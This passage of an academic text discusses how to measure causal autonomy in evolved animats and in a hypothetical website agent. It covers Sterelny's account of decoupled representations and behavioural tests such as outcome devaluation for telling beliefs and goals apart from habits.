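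In the formula for α, the numerator is the probability that the nodes were in state x, given what the motor then did. The denominator is the same probability with the link between the nodes and the motor cut where this makes the least difference. The cause is the group of nodes with the highest α. For example, if a motor copies one hidden node and the motor is on, the probability that the node was on is 1. With the link cut, the probability would be one half, so the ratio is 2 and α is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

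Juel and colleagues describe an animat moving right. A sensor and a hidden node together kept its left motor off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden nodes switched its right motor on (0.415 bits) and also caused the combined state of the two motors (another 0.415 bits). To find the internal share, Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the nodes in the cause, so the hidden nodes account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56%. The animat's other sensor connects directly to both motors but played no part in this movement, though it did in a later one. The same action by the same creature can therefore have different causes at different times, which a single score for the whole system would hide.

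After finding which nodes caused each movement, they also looked one step earlier for what had caused those nodes' states, and so on. This *back-tracking* stopped when only sensors remained or after 15 steps.

Both harder conditions produced longer and more complex chains of causes than the baseline (the one-sensor comparisons use the 11 successful populations). But only the one-sensor animats had a higher internal share of causes. According to Juel and colleagues, these animats made up for the missing sensor by relying more on memory. The animats with the hard task had to tell more kinds of block apart with the same few movements, so they needed more from both their hidden nodes and their sensors, and their internal share stayed about the same.

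Some of the difference may come simply from having fewer sensors. Hidden nodes make up four of the six nodes (67%) that can move a two-sensor animat, and four of the five (80%) that can move a one-sensor animat. If every node were equally likely to be part of a cause, removing a sensor would raise the internal share even if the animat remembered nothing more. This can't fully explain the difference, because the causal strength of the hidden nodes also rose in absolute terms. The 11 populations are also the few that solved a problem most could not, so they show what success with one sensor requires rather than how losing a sensor usually affects a brain.

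### Different measures disagree

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on one set of animats, which had to follow a winding path where symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest condition, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the other two, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an animat usually did best to learn and remember them. She analysed the 97 animats that completed every path, 50 from the easiest condition and 31 and 16 from the others.

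| Measure | What it varied with |
| --- | --- |
| Bertschinger and colleagues' A_m, over four steps of sensor input | The task. It was about 0 bits with fixed symbols and about 1 bit with changing ones, and hardly differed between animats with the same task |
| A causal version of A_m | Both. It was higher with changing symbols, but also differed considerably between animats with the same task |
| Internal share of the causes of each action | The individual animat. It varied widely within every task and did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy |
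| Integrated information (Φ) | The wiring. It was 0 for every animat whose hidden nodes did not feed back to one another |

Albantakis thinks the 1 bit in the first row is probably the animat's memory of which symbol means left. The animat got this information from its environment, so the bit might vanish if the measure included a longer history, as it did for the device that copied the previous light. She warns that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. But she argues that we shouldn't discount memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

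The results show that "caused from within" can mean several things. One animat had a high internal share of causes but no integrated information. The internal share is the most direct test of whether a particular action came from inside the system. A_m better reflects how much the task required the animats to remember.

### Does an agent need feedback?

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis also defends the stronger claim that a system is causally autonomous only if its parts form an integrated whole. She measures integration with integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. A group of parts has integrated information, written Φ, if every part both affects and depends on the others. Roughly, Φ is the information that would be lost if we cut the group in two at its weakest point.

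In a *feed-forward* network, signals run in one direction from the sensors to the motors. Some part of the network is therefore always unaffected by the rest, so Φ is 0. Albantakis compares two animats that both solved the block-catching task perfectly. One had a feed-forward brain, and the other had two hidden nodes that fed back to each other. On her view, the first animat is "a cascade of switches", and any border around it is arbitrary. She considers the two hidden nodes in the second animat a small autonomous entity, because their effects on each other set its border, whatever an observer chooses. The animat's sensors and motors lie outside that border.

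One objection is that this makes agency depend on wiring that has no effect on behaviour. We can unroll a network with feedback into a feed-forward one by adding a layer for each time step, and Albantakis accepts that, with enough parts, a feed-forward network could in principle do any task. Two machines could then respond identically in every experiment though only one was an agent, and it would be hard to explain why the difference mattered.

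She replies that agency depends on what a system *is*, not what it does. She also argues that integration has practical advantages, since an integrated network adapts more easily and needs fewer parts and connections than a feed-forward network that does the same job. In the simple block-catching task, 6 of the 13 populations with perfect scores evolved feedback, so feedback seemed to bring no advantage. In a harder task that needed more memory, the animats developed more integrated brains.

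The practical advantages explain why evolution would favour integrated brains, but they don't show that a feed-forward machine fails to act. The first part of her reply is better, because anyone persuaded by Block's look-up machine already accepts that two systems can behave alike and differ in agency. But Block's machine never compares one outcome with another, which is something we can connect to acting. A feed-forward planner lacks unity, but it could compare outcomes, and the comparison could cause its choice.

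Integration therefore seems more relevant to whether there is a single thing that acts than to whether an action was caused from within. Even on the first question, it is one proposal among several. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) objects that we should define agency independently of any account of consciousness. Albantakis could answer that we can calculate Φ without believing that it measures consciousness, but we would then need another reason to think that Φ identifies agents.

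### A ladder of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that doesn't require integration. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system maps each input directly to an output and remembers nothing. A Class II system has internal states that carry the effects of earlier inputs, but handles them by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

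Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

Here I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that turns the input into the response, and G is how that rule changes. Kagan and colleagues claim that an agent must belong to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent.

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes by simulating a thermostat, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When they plotted output against input, the ordinary memristor's curve kept retracing the same loop, while the adjustable one's loop gradually drifted. This shows how to look from outside for a change in a system's rule, but they acknowledge that they don't precisely quantify how adaptive a system is.

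The bigger problem is telling a change of rule from a change of state. If we treat T as another internal state and G as part of a fixed rule, a Class III system becomes Class II. Floridi and Sanders faced the same difficulty with the model-free player's table of scores, and they answered it by choosing a level of abstraction. Kagan and colleagues can't really use this answer, because they want a property that doesn't depend on the observer. They also classify their own examples inconsistently, listing on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, another name for the same kind, in Class II.

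The condition is also probably not necessary for agency. If someone switches off a planner's ability to learn, the planner falls to Class II, even if it did not need to learn anything at the time. It would be odd to say that it then stopped acting. The hierarchy is more useful as a test for learning than for agency.

### Determinism and design

A deterministic system can have causal autonomy. All the animats in these studies are deterministic, so an animat in the same state with the same input will always do the same thing. The internal share of causes was still above zero for at least some of them, because the calculation depends on what would have happened if an internal state had been different. Albantakis explicitly applies her notion of causal autonomy to deterministic systems as well as random ones.

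Wandschneider (2010), in *The Problem of Determinism*, likewise argues that autonomy is compatible with determinism and that quantum randomness is irrelevant to it. He thinks knowledge is what matters, because it makes planning and choice possible. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires an agent's "will" to come from a non-random internal process. The agent must also be able to act otherwise in similar circumstances if that process produces a different will. The XOR device passes a very basic version of this test, since the same light leads to a different press when M is different. The coin-tossing device can also act otherwise, but only at random.

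People, too, would fail a stricter test requiring that nothing outside an agent ultimately explain why it has the states it has. They could pass only if some of their actions had no earlier causes, and then it is hard to see what would make those actions theirs.

None of the measures can detect a designer's influence, which is a more practical worry. Albantakis decided which blocks her animats had to catch, and she describes the scientist as setting "the goals for survival". This rule was the same on every trial, and conditioning on something that never varies removes no information. If an operator sends a delivery robot a new destination every night, however, the message does vary, so conditioning on it removes most of the robot's apparent autonomy about where it goes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a machine is free of its designer's influence. To measure that influence, we would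 have to compare machines built to different designs.

Still, choosing what counts as success is different from choosing each action. The animats' wiring evolved, and nobody decided how an animat should move when a block of size 3 drifted in from the left. The animat's own state at that moment helped cause the movement. The programmers of Block's machine had considered every reply in advance. A designer defeats causal autonomy to the extent that her choices settle particular actions, much as the puppeteer's do. If she settles only the goal, she leaves the actions to the machine, though we may still doubt that the goal is its own.

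### From eight nodes to large networks

The causal measures need a table of what the system would do next from every possible state. A network of eight on/off nodes has a manageable 256 states, but one with 32 nodes has over four billion, and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For integrated information (Φ), the investigator must also compare ways of dividing the network. *Hybrid Life* (2022) reports that Aguilera and Di Paolo avoided this in 2018 by approximating Φ, which let them study Ising models of possibly infinite size. These are idealised physics models of many simple two-state units that influence one another, not trained networks.

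Bertschinger and colleagues' measure needs only samples of behaviour, and Ingel and colleagues applied it to a network trained by trial and reward. The network had to match a repeating pattern of symbols (2, 1, 1) that was sometimes hidden from it. Its memory had 32 units, but they sorted the contents into 15 states to make the calculation possible. They varied how often the pattern was hidden and trained 30 networks at each setting. When the pattern was hidden no more than half the time, the environment gave most of the information about the network's next state, and the network's present state added only a small part. When the pattern was hidden more often, the present state added the larger part. This fits Juel and colleagues' result with one sensor, where the system also relied more on its own states when it could sense less.

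Learning doesn't always make a system more autonomous. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, autonomy rose as the creatures adapted. But when Ingel and colleagues trained another program to collect food on a small grid, its autonomy scores fell. If the food rarely disappeared, the best policy was always to go after it, so the program's direction depended entirely on the food's location. Its earlier behaviour was clumsier but depended more on its own state.

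A network with 32 memory units is tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of parameters. Sorting a network's states into bins also becomes less informative as the network grows, because states that lead to very different actions may end up in the same bin.

For a large system, changing one chosen stored state is more practical. The investigator could run the website agent's Friday many times from the same starting point, deleting Monday's note in half the runs. Suppose the agent restarts the server in 90% of the runs with the note and 10% of those without it. The note then contributes about 0.53 bits of information to the decision. She can calculate this without examining the network's internals, but she has to know which stored state to change, and the figure applies only to that note in that situation.

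## How stored beliefs and goals loosen dependence on the current stimulus

Deleting Monday's note can show that the note helped cause Friday's restart, but a stored state can cause an action and still be of very little use. If the note contained only "restart on Friday", it would be a delayed reflex, like the device that pressed wherever the light was last time. A note that backups use up the server's memory can be much more useful, because the agent could respond by restarting the server before the next backup, moving the backup to another hour, or advising the owner to buy more memory.

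Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) explains how states with this range of uses could have evolved from simple reflexes. We can illustrate his account with the reed warbler, a bird in whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs, and the software that maintains the website.

### Sterelny's ladder

The bottom step is a *detection system*, which links a single cue to a single response. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes Sterelny's example of a cockroach that runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air. A warbler with a detection system for cuckoo eggs might throw out any egg of the wrong colour. On the website, the equivalent is a short script that restarts the server whenever a certain error code appears.

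Detection systems require few resources, and they work well in what Sterelny calls an *informationally transparent* environment, where the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to what matters to it. If cuckoo eggs were always the wrong colour and the warbler's own eggs never were, she would gain nothing from a more complex method of telling them apart.

In a *translucent* environment, a signal can have more than one cause. The error code may come from a crashed server, a badly written page or a dropped connection. The environment is *hostile* if another party causes the confusion for its own benefit. Cuckoo eggs can look very like the host's, and some predators catch fireflies by copying their mating flashes. An attacker who learned what sets off the restart script could keep the website offline by triggering it repeatedly.

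*Robust tracking*, the next step, combines several cues. Sterelny thinks that real reed warblers do this, responding to an egg's size, colour and shape, to when it appeared, and to whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. A cuckoo has to get several things right at once to fool them. The script could similarly check memory use and response times before restarting the server. The warbler has to retain some trace of having seen the cuckoo after it leaves, so robust tracking may already involve a stored state. But that state only helps the warbler decide whether to reject an egg.

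A system has *response breadth* if it can respond to the same thing in more than one way. Suppose a warbler that recognises a cuckoo's egg either throws it out or abandons the nest, depending on how much of the season is left. The website software might restart the server, send visitors to a second one, or wait. Response breadth is useful when the best response varies and the wrong one does serious harm.

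Sterelny says a system that combines robust tracking with response breadth has *decoupled representations*, which are internal states that track some aspect of the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. For example, a warbler might remember that cuckoos keep watch from the trees at one end of the reed bed. That memory could affect which eggs she rejects, how long she leaves the nest, and where she builds next year. The agent's note about backups has a similar range of uses, including some that had not come up when the agent wrote it. Sterelny calls such states belief-like. In a passage quoted in *Decoupled Representation* (2005), he describes true beliefs as a "fuel for success" because they help an animal with many different actions.

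On Sterelny's account, evolution favours a step up this ladder only if the benefits of better control outweigh the drawbacks and the means are available, so animals don't inevitably climb it. Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, notes that deciding using representations tends to be slower than reacting by reflex. A cockroach that had to work out what caused a gust of air before fleeing would often be eaten. Schulz argues, though, that using representations is more efficient overall in some circumstances.

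### Is a wide range of responses enough?

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) doubts that response breadth is the right sign of decoupling. A vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert. The monkey may have three detection systems, for "eagle close", "eagle at middle distance" and "eagle far away", each with a fixed response, rather than one recognition with three possible responses. The warbler's two responses to a cuckoo's egg could likewise be fixed responses to "cuckoo egg, early" and "cuckoo egg, late".

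Sterelny answers that at least the representation of the eagle as such is not tied to one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers to test whether a state leads to different responses when it combines with different motivations. An animal that recognises a fruit tree may lie in its shade when it is hot and climb it when it is hungry. The tree hasn't changed, and a finer perception of it wouldn't explain the difference in behaviour.

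Even this test is not conclusive, because the animal may respond to the shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry, so that each perception still has only one use. Frogs seem to work like this. The visual information that guides a frog's tongue is different from the information that steers it around obstacles, and damage to its visual system can impair one ability and spare the other.

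Papineau also compares two ways in which a rat could learn to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has learned only to respond to the bell, it will press whether it is hungry or not. If it has learned what the lever brings, it will press only when hungry. Outcome devaluation experiments rely on this difference. The second rat could also learn to pull a chain for water when it hears the same bell and is thirsty, so it can use the bell in more than one pursuit. But its knowledge that the lever brings food may still be only a disposition to press when hungry, in which case that knowledge can't guide any other action. The same is true of what a model-free player has learned about a move.

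*Decoupled Representation* points out that a system can have a wide range of responses without decoupling, and vice versa. An animal might choose among many responses using only cues in front of it. Another might draw on long-term memory to make a single yes-or-no decision. A wide range of responses is therefore evidence of decoupling, particularly if the range depends on what the system wants, but not proof of it.

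### States that describe and states that direct

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a grocery list, which a shopper can use as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what she has bought. If the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the contents are wrong when the list is a guide, and the list is wrong when it is a record. Goals are like the guide and beliefs are like the record.

Some states seem to both describe a situation and direct the response to it. Ruth Millikan calls these *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When ants detect oleic acid from a decaying corpse, they carry the corpse out of the nest, and we can't find separate states in the ant for "there is a corpse here" and "get rid of it". The restart script has such a state too, since the same signal represents a crash and triggers the restart.

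A state that both describes the world and directs action isn't always primitive. Millikan (1995) suggests in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations* that human intentions are such states. Someone's intention to catch the early train leads her to go to the station. It also represents where she will be at nine o'clock, which she can use for many purposes, such as arranging her other plans.

Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that if we add Millikan's claim that simple representations are of this two-sided type, then all representations must be. If he is right, an investigator can't use the theory's account of content to tell beliefs from goals. She could still tell them apart by how the system uses them, which an experiment can reveal.

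In the 1990s, Peter Gärdenfors distinguished two kinds of representation by what they stand for. A *cued* representation stands for something that is present or that a recent situation brought to mind. A *detached* representation can stand for things that are neither present nor recently prompted. A chimpanzee seems to have a detached representation of future termite fishing when it leaves a termite mound, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and comes back to fish.

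A warbler who rejects an egg a few minutes after seeing a cuckoo needs only a cued representation. If she took cuckoos into account when choosing a nest site the following spring, before any had arrived, her representation would be detached. By this standard, it is less impressive for the website agent to use its note on Friday, when a backup has just started, than to consult it on a quiet Wednesday to plan next month's timetable.

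### Counting the links

In 1959, the psychologist Neal Miller gave a simple argument for placing an internal state between causes and effects. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. Each of these makes it press a bar for water more often, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. Connecting each cause directly to each effect would take nine links, but only six are needed if all three causes act on a single state of thirst, which then produces the three effects.

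With *m* causes and *n* effects, direct connections need *mn* links and a shared state needs *m* + *n*. The saving is

mn − (m + n) = (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1.

With only one cause or one effect, a shared state adds a link. With two of each, the number of links is the same with or without it. Beyond that, the saving grows quickly. Five causes and four effects need 20 direct links but only 9 through a shared state. A shared state therefore reduces the number of links when a system has several cues and several responses, which are the conditions under which Sterelny expects decoupled representations. It also makes the system easier to extend. If the website software responds to five warning signs, a programmer who adds another remedy must write five rules without a shared state but only one with it.

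This explains why shared states might evolve or be engineered, but it doesn't show that any particular system has one. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* describes a dispute about chimpanzees that depended on whether they have such a state. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee had a slight head start and tended to go for the hidden piece, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent.

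Tomasello and Call argued that a single understanding of what others can see would explain this result and several similar ones, whereas a sceptic would need a separate rule for each. Povinelli and Vonk replied that the chimpanzee has to notice barriers and eyes either way, so crediting it with an idea of seeing only adds another representation. Fitzpatrick observes that the two sides measure simplicity differently. Tomasello and Call prefer an explanation that unifies the chimpanzee's responses under one idea, while Povinelli and Vonk prefer one that gives it as few representations as possible. He finds Tomasello and Call's argument more plausible, but we can't settle what is inside a chimpanzee by simplicity alone when people disagree about how to measure it.

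A better reason to believe in a shared state is that it makes predictions that separate links don't. Suppose bar presses and drinking both increase in proportion to thirst. If dry food adds 10 presses and 4 ml of drinking, and the salt injection adds 15 presses, then the injection raises thirst 1.5 times as much as the food does and should add 6 ml of drinking. Nine separate links would allow any amount. If the injection added only 1 ml, a single thirst state that works this way could not be the whole explanation.

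The investigator can also hold the cause fixed. If all the rats have eaten the same dry meal, and those that press the bar most also drink most, the meal can't explain why the two responses vary together. Something else must affect both, perhaps thirst or a difference in how active the rats generally are.

*Black box inference* (1998) proposes an empirical procedure for comparing models with and without such intermediate states, and applies it to experiments on conditioning and on chimpanzees' understanding of minds. Clatterbuck is more cautious, and thinks that the usual statistical criteria, which balance a model's fit against its complexity, show the advantages of intermediate states but don't provide a way to test for them. With a machine, an investigator can do better by changing the suspected state and seeing whether all the responses change with it.

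A shared state also need not be a belief. Suppose three smoke detectors feed a control panel that rings a bell, closes the fire doors and calls the fire brigade. Connecting each detector directly to each response would take nine links, but connecting them through a single "alarm" state in the panel takes six. That state always sets off all three responses together, though, so the panel is closer to a detection system with one complicated response. A large neural network has so many connections that saving a few is a weak reason to expect a shared state inside it, so researchers have to look for one by probing the network.

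### Do goals need the same explanation?

A system that can respond in many ways needs something to settle which response it makes. Sterelny doubts that this usually requires a represented goal, so what we have said about beliefs may not all apply to goals.

Sterelny argues that an animal's internal environment is much friendlier than the world around it. A cuckoo gains by deceiving a warbler, but the warbler's stomach would gain nothing by sending her brain false signals, since they survive or die together. Evolution should therefore make signals of need clear and reliable. Thirst indicates a shortage of water, and if it conflicts with fear, a built-in order of priority can determine which one the animal acts on. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when thirst already prompts it to drink.

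He accepts that humans, and perhaps a few other species, represent goals, but thinks simpler procedures control much of even our behaviour. He refers approvingly to Rodney Brooks's work of the early 1990s, which held that intelligent systems could consist, roughly, of hierarchies of detection systems.

Spurrett replies that a body can be translucent without being hostile. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect sugar. Even feeling cold involves combining signals from different receptors in different places. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. In a later paper, *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018), he adds that there is hostility within bodies too, because they contain parasites and an animal's own genes can have conflicting interests.

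Spurrett also argues that an animal could know its needs perfectly and still not know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one may have to choose between a waterhole that is close but dangerous and one that is safe but far away. Similarly, chess players find it hard to choose a move even though they can see the whole board.

This argument applies especially well to machines. Engineers can give the website agent an exact reading of how much money it has left, so noisy internal signals are much less of a problem than for an animal. But the agent can't decide from the reading alone whether to spend the money on more memory or a second server. A fixed order of priority can help, but attackers can exploit it. If security always outranked keeping the site online, an attacker could take the site down with false security alarms.

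Spurrett's remaining objection is to what Sterelny counts as a preference. Sterelny's preferences represent states of the world to aim for, and let an animal reason from ends to means. Spurrett thinks the core of the ordinary notion of desire is strength of motivation. When an animal can't do two things at once, it does the one it wants more. To choose between them, it needs only a value for each action or situation, based on the reward it expects.

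In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett uses model-free learning to show that such preferences could have evolved before beliefs, since a model-free player ranks its moves without any record of what they lead to. He warns that model-free programs often get help no animal gets. A chess program, for example, may receive the exact position without having to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. Still, he thinks recognising the current situation falls well short of belief, because even the simplest belief-like state must be usable when its cue is absent.

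Spurrett makes a good case that evolution would favour stored values, but this only partly answers Sterelny. A score of 0.8 for moving left doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, so it isn't a goal. Spurrett agrees that reasoning from ends to means is probably rare in other animals and incomplete in humans. A machine could therefore have preferences in his sense, and act on them effectively, without having any goals.

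### Ward's test for goals

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) distinguishes representations from mere triggers. On her account, a *directive state* (one that shapes what a system does) is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing about an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, because it can produce the contraction in only one way. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads to grasping can count as a representation, because it can bring about a grasp through different finger movements, depending on the object and the hand's position.

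"Specific" here means roughly that small changes in the state lead to corresponding small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum help a person keep her balance while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing, since they contribute in the same way to all sorts of actions. "Could" matters because a state that has always produced a grasp in the same way still counts if it would produce the grasp differently when something blocked the usual way.

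For the website agent, the command "restart the server" triggers one operation. The task "keep the site running" is a much better candidate for a goal, because it can lead the agent to restart the server, move a backup or rent more memory. If the user changes the task to keeping only the shop pages running, the agent's efforts should shift to those pages. The model-free player's score for moving left fails the test, because it can only make the player more likely to move left.

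Beliefs and goals are both flexible. A belief can serve many goals because it isn't tied to a particular outcome, and a goal can be achieved in different ways even though it is tied to an outcome.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two ways of moving blood around the body, the heart seems to represent the circulation of blood. Ward suggests we might let the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, though whether something is a representation would then depend on what we were trying to explain. Or we might count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, though she admits this could be circular.

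An investigator can reduce the problem by listing, before the test begins, the behaviours she will count as different, and by choosing ones that differ in more than detail. Restarting a server with two slightly different commands is weak evidence of a goal, but moving visitors to another server after finding the restart command disabled is much stronger evidence.

### Does decoupling pick out beliefs?

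Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition of decoupled representation does not capture belief-like states. He also argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, occurs everywhere among multicellular animals.

This sort of definition could be too broad. For example, the body releases adrenaline in response to several kinds of threat, and the adrenaline can outlast the threat and affects the heart, lungs and digestion. A raised adrenaline level therefore has many causes and many effects, but it is hardly a belief that there is danger.

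Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account against Christensen, whom he takes to argue that Sterelny's most complex control system evolved as early as the nervous system. Walmsley denies that the evidence calls for a major revision of the account, but he concedes that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control develops into complex control. He also accepts Akins and Pollon's argument that Sterelny's detection systems leave a great deal of basic behaviour unexplained. Much behaviour involves continuous coordination, with no sharp boundary between input and output. A warbler landing on a swaying reed adjusts her wings and feet the whole way down, and each adjustment changes what she senses next. Walmsley adds this kind of coordination to Sterelny's account.

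Christensen's criticism is strong against any test that merely counts causes and effects. It is weaker if we add Papineau's requirement, because adrenaline speeds up the heart whatever the animal is trying to achieve, while the effects of a belief depend on the animal's goals. Spurrett's condition that a state be usable in the absence of its cue also helps answer the criticism. The giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs' eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them because it releases a hormone that inhibits its mouth movements. It needs no stored belief about its offspring to do this.

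If many simple animals still passed this stricter test, we should probably accept that simple beliefs are common. We shouldn't use a definition to decide in advance how widespread decoupled representations are. Sterelny suspected that they may have appeared only with the social intelligence of great apes, while Papineau expects them to be much more widespread.

### A checklist for stored states

The list below leaves out robust tracking because Sterelny allows that a single cue could in principle produce a decoupled representation. He thinks this is unlikely to evolve, though, since a belief that guides many actions needs to be reliable. Most of the conditions can be met to different degrees, so an investigator should record how far a state meets each one. The examples use the website agent's note about backups and its task of keeping the site running.

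1. The state outlasts its cause. Delete Monday's error log and check whether the note still affects what the agent does on Friday.
2. The state makes a difference when the current stimulus stays the same. Give the agent the same log with and without the note, as with the stored bit in the XOR device, and compare its actions.
3. The system can use the state when nothing present prompts it. On a day with no backup, ask the agent to plan next month's timetable and see whether it allows for the memory problem.
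4. The state informs several different actions, including at least one that it has not informed before. Check whether the note affects restarts, timetables and advice about what to buy.
5. Changing the content of the state changes all those actions to match. Replace "backups" with "software updates" in the note, and the agent should restart the server before updates, reschedule them and give different advice.
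6. If the state is a belief, its effect depends on the goal. Keep the note but ask the agent to make a test copy of the site fail, and it should now start a backup when the copy is busiest.
7. If the state is a goal, the system pursues the same outcome by different means when circumstances change. Disable the restart command, and the agent should try another way to keep the site running.

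## Behavioural tests for stored beliefs and goals

The website agent's note is a line of text in a file, which an investigator can rewrite. Nobody can rewrite a rat's memory of what a lever does, so psychologists tested whether rats act on beliefs and goals by changing the rat's world and checking whether its behaviour changed as those beliefs and goals would predict. The same experiments work on machines, including those whose internal states we can't read.

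### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 analysis. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the two interact rationally to produce the action. The belief must be instrumental, that is, about what the action brings about, and the desire must be for that result. A rat that wants food and believes that pressing a lever brings food then has a reason to press, much as Davidson's man had a reason to flip the switch.

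The belief and the desire need different tests. If the rat presses because of what it believes the lever does, it should press less once the lever stops doing that. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less once it no longer wants it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, use the same two conditions to define *goal-directed* behaviour and contrast it with *habit*, in which a stimulus triggers a response without any representation of the outcome.

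Heyes and Dickinson made their criteria strict because people use beliefs and desires to explain almost anything, even a sunflower turning towards the light. They thought we could take such explanations literally only if we specified when to reject them. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, since we can always save the claim by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and recommended their criteria as a practical guide rather than a decisive proof.

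### Making the reward worthless

The best-known test of this kind is *outcome devaluation*. In the original experiment, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then used injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the other food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

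Both groups of rats had learned to press the lever and both had felt ill, but only one group had come to dislike the food the lever produced, and that group pressed less. Those rats had never received the food from the lever after coming to dislike it, so they could not have learned directly that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They apparently combined their earlier learning that the lever gives this food with their later learning that the food is bad.

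*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a later design with two actions. The animal might learn to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward. If the animal were merely less hungry or less active, it would do less of both actions. An animal that remembers which action leads to which reward will mainly cut back on the action that earns the reward it has just had its fill of.

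*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* reports a human version. Participants used a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right and learned which snack each tilt produced. They had to answer six questions in a row correctly before they could continue. The experimenters then told them one snack was now worth fewer credits, and let them tilt the machine either way without seeing what came out. A participant who favoured the more valuable snack had to be relying on memory.

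### Two learning machines

Comparing two machines that learn to press a lever shows why the test works. Each press yields food with probability 0.9, and food is worth 1. Pressing also takes a little effort, so a machine that expects nothing from pressing will rest.

| | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it stores about pressing | A score of 0.9 | Pressing leads to food with probability 0.9, and food is worth 1 |
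| Value of pressing after training | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Value of pressing once food is worthless | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| What it does at the start of the test | Presses | Rests |

Before devaluation, the two machines behave identically. The experimenter then removes the lever and lets each machine learn that the food is now worth 0. The model-free learner lowers its score for eating the food, but its score for pressing stays at 0.9 because it updates a move's score only after making that move. The model-based learner updates only the value of food, and the next time it can press the lever, it uses that value to calculate that pressing is worth 0.

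The test must not deliver the food, because the model-free learner could then learn the food's new value from experience. Suppose that after each press, the learner moves its score for pressing a tenth of the way towards the value of what it has just received. If the test delivered worthless food, the score would fall from 0.9 to about 0.31 after ten presses and 0.11 after twenty. A second model-free learner, for which the food was still worth 1, would stay at around 0.9. An investigator who counted presses over the whole session would see a difference between the two and might wrongly conclude that the first learner had worked out the consequences of the devaluation.

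If no food arrives at all, the score still falls to about 0.31 after ten presses, but it falls just as fast for the learner that still values food. Any difference between the two learners must then come from what they stored before the test. Adams and Dickinson needed a comparison group because their rats could learn during the test that the lever had stopped working. With a machine, the investigator can switch off learning during the test.

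The devaluation test therefore shows whether a system stores what an action leads to separately from how good that result is. In the model-based learner, these two states are very simple versions of a belief and a goal.

### Habits

Rats can behave like either machine, depending on how much training they have had. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them an aversion to the food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with much more training kept pressing.

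The test result therefore applies to a particular action at a particular stage of training, not to the animal in general. Someone who tested only the overtrained rats might conclude that rats have no goals, even though those same rats would probably have passed a few weeks earlier.

Dickinson's explanation is that an animal pressing at a high, steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes. He and his colleagues tested this with people who performed two actions to earn different video clips. Everyone practised each action the same number of times, but some could choose between the actions throughout training, while others practised one at a time. The experimenters then showed everyone one of the clips until they tired of it. Those who had been able to choose during training switched to the action that earned the other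 clip, while the others performed both actions equally often. The variety of a machine's training may therefore matter as much as its length.

### Changing what the action does

*Contingency degradation* tests the belief rather than the desire. The food keeps its value, but the experimenter also gives it to the animal when it hasn't pressed, so pressing no longer makes much difference. An animal that keeps track of what pressing achieves should press less.

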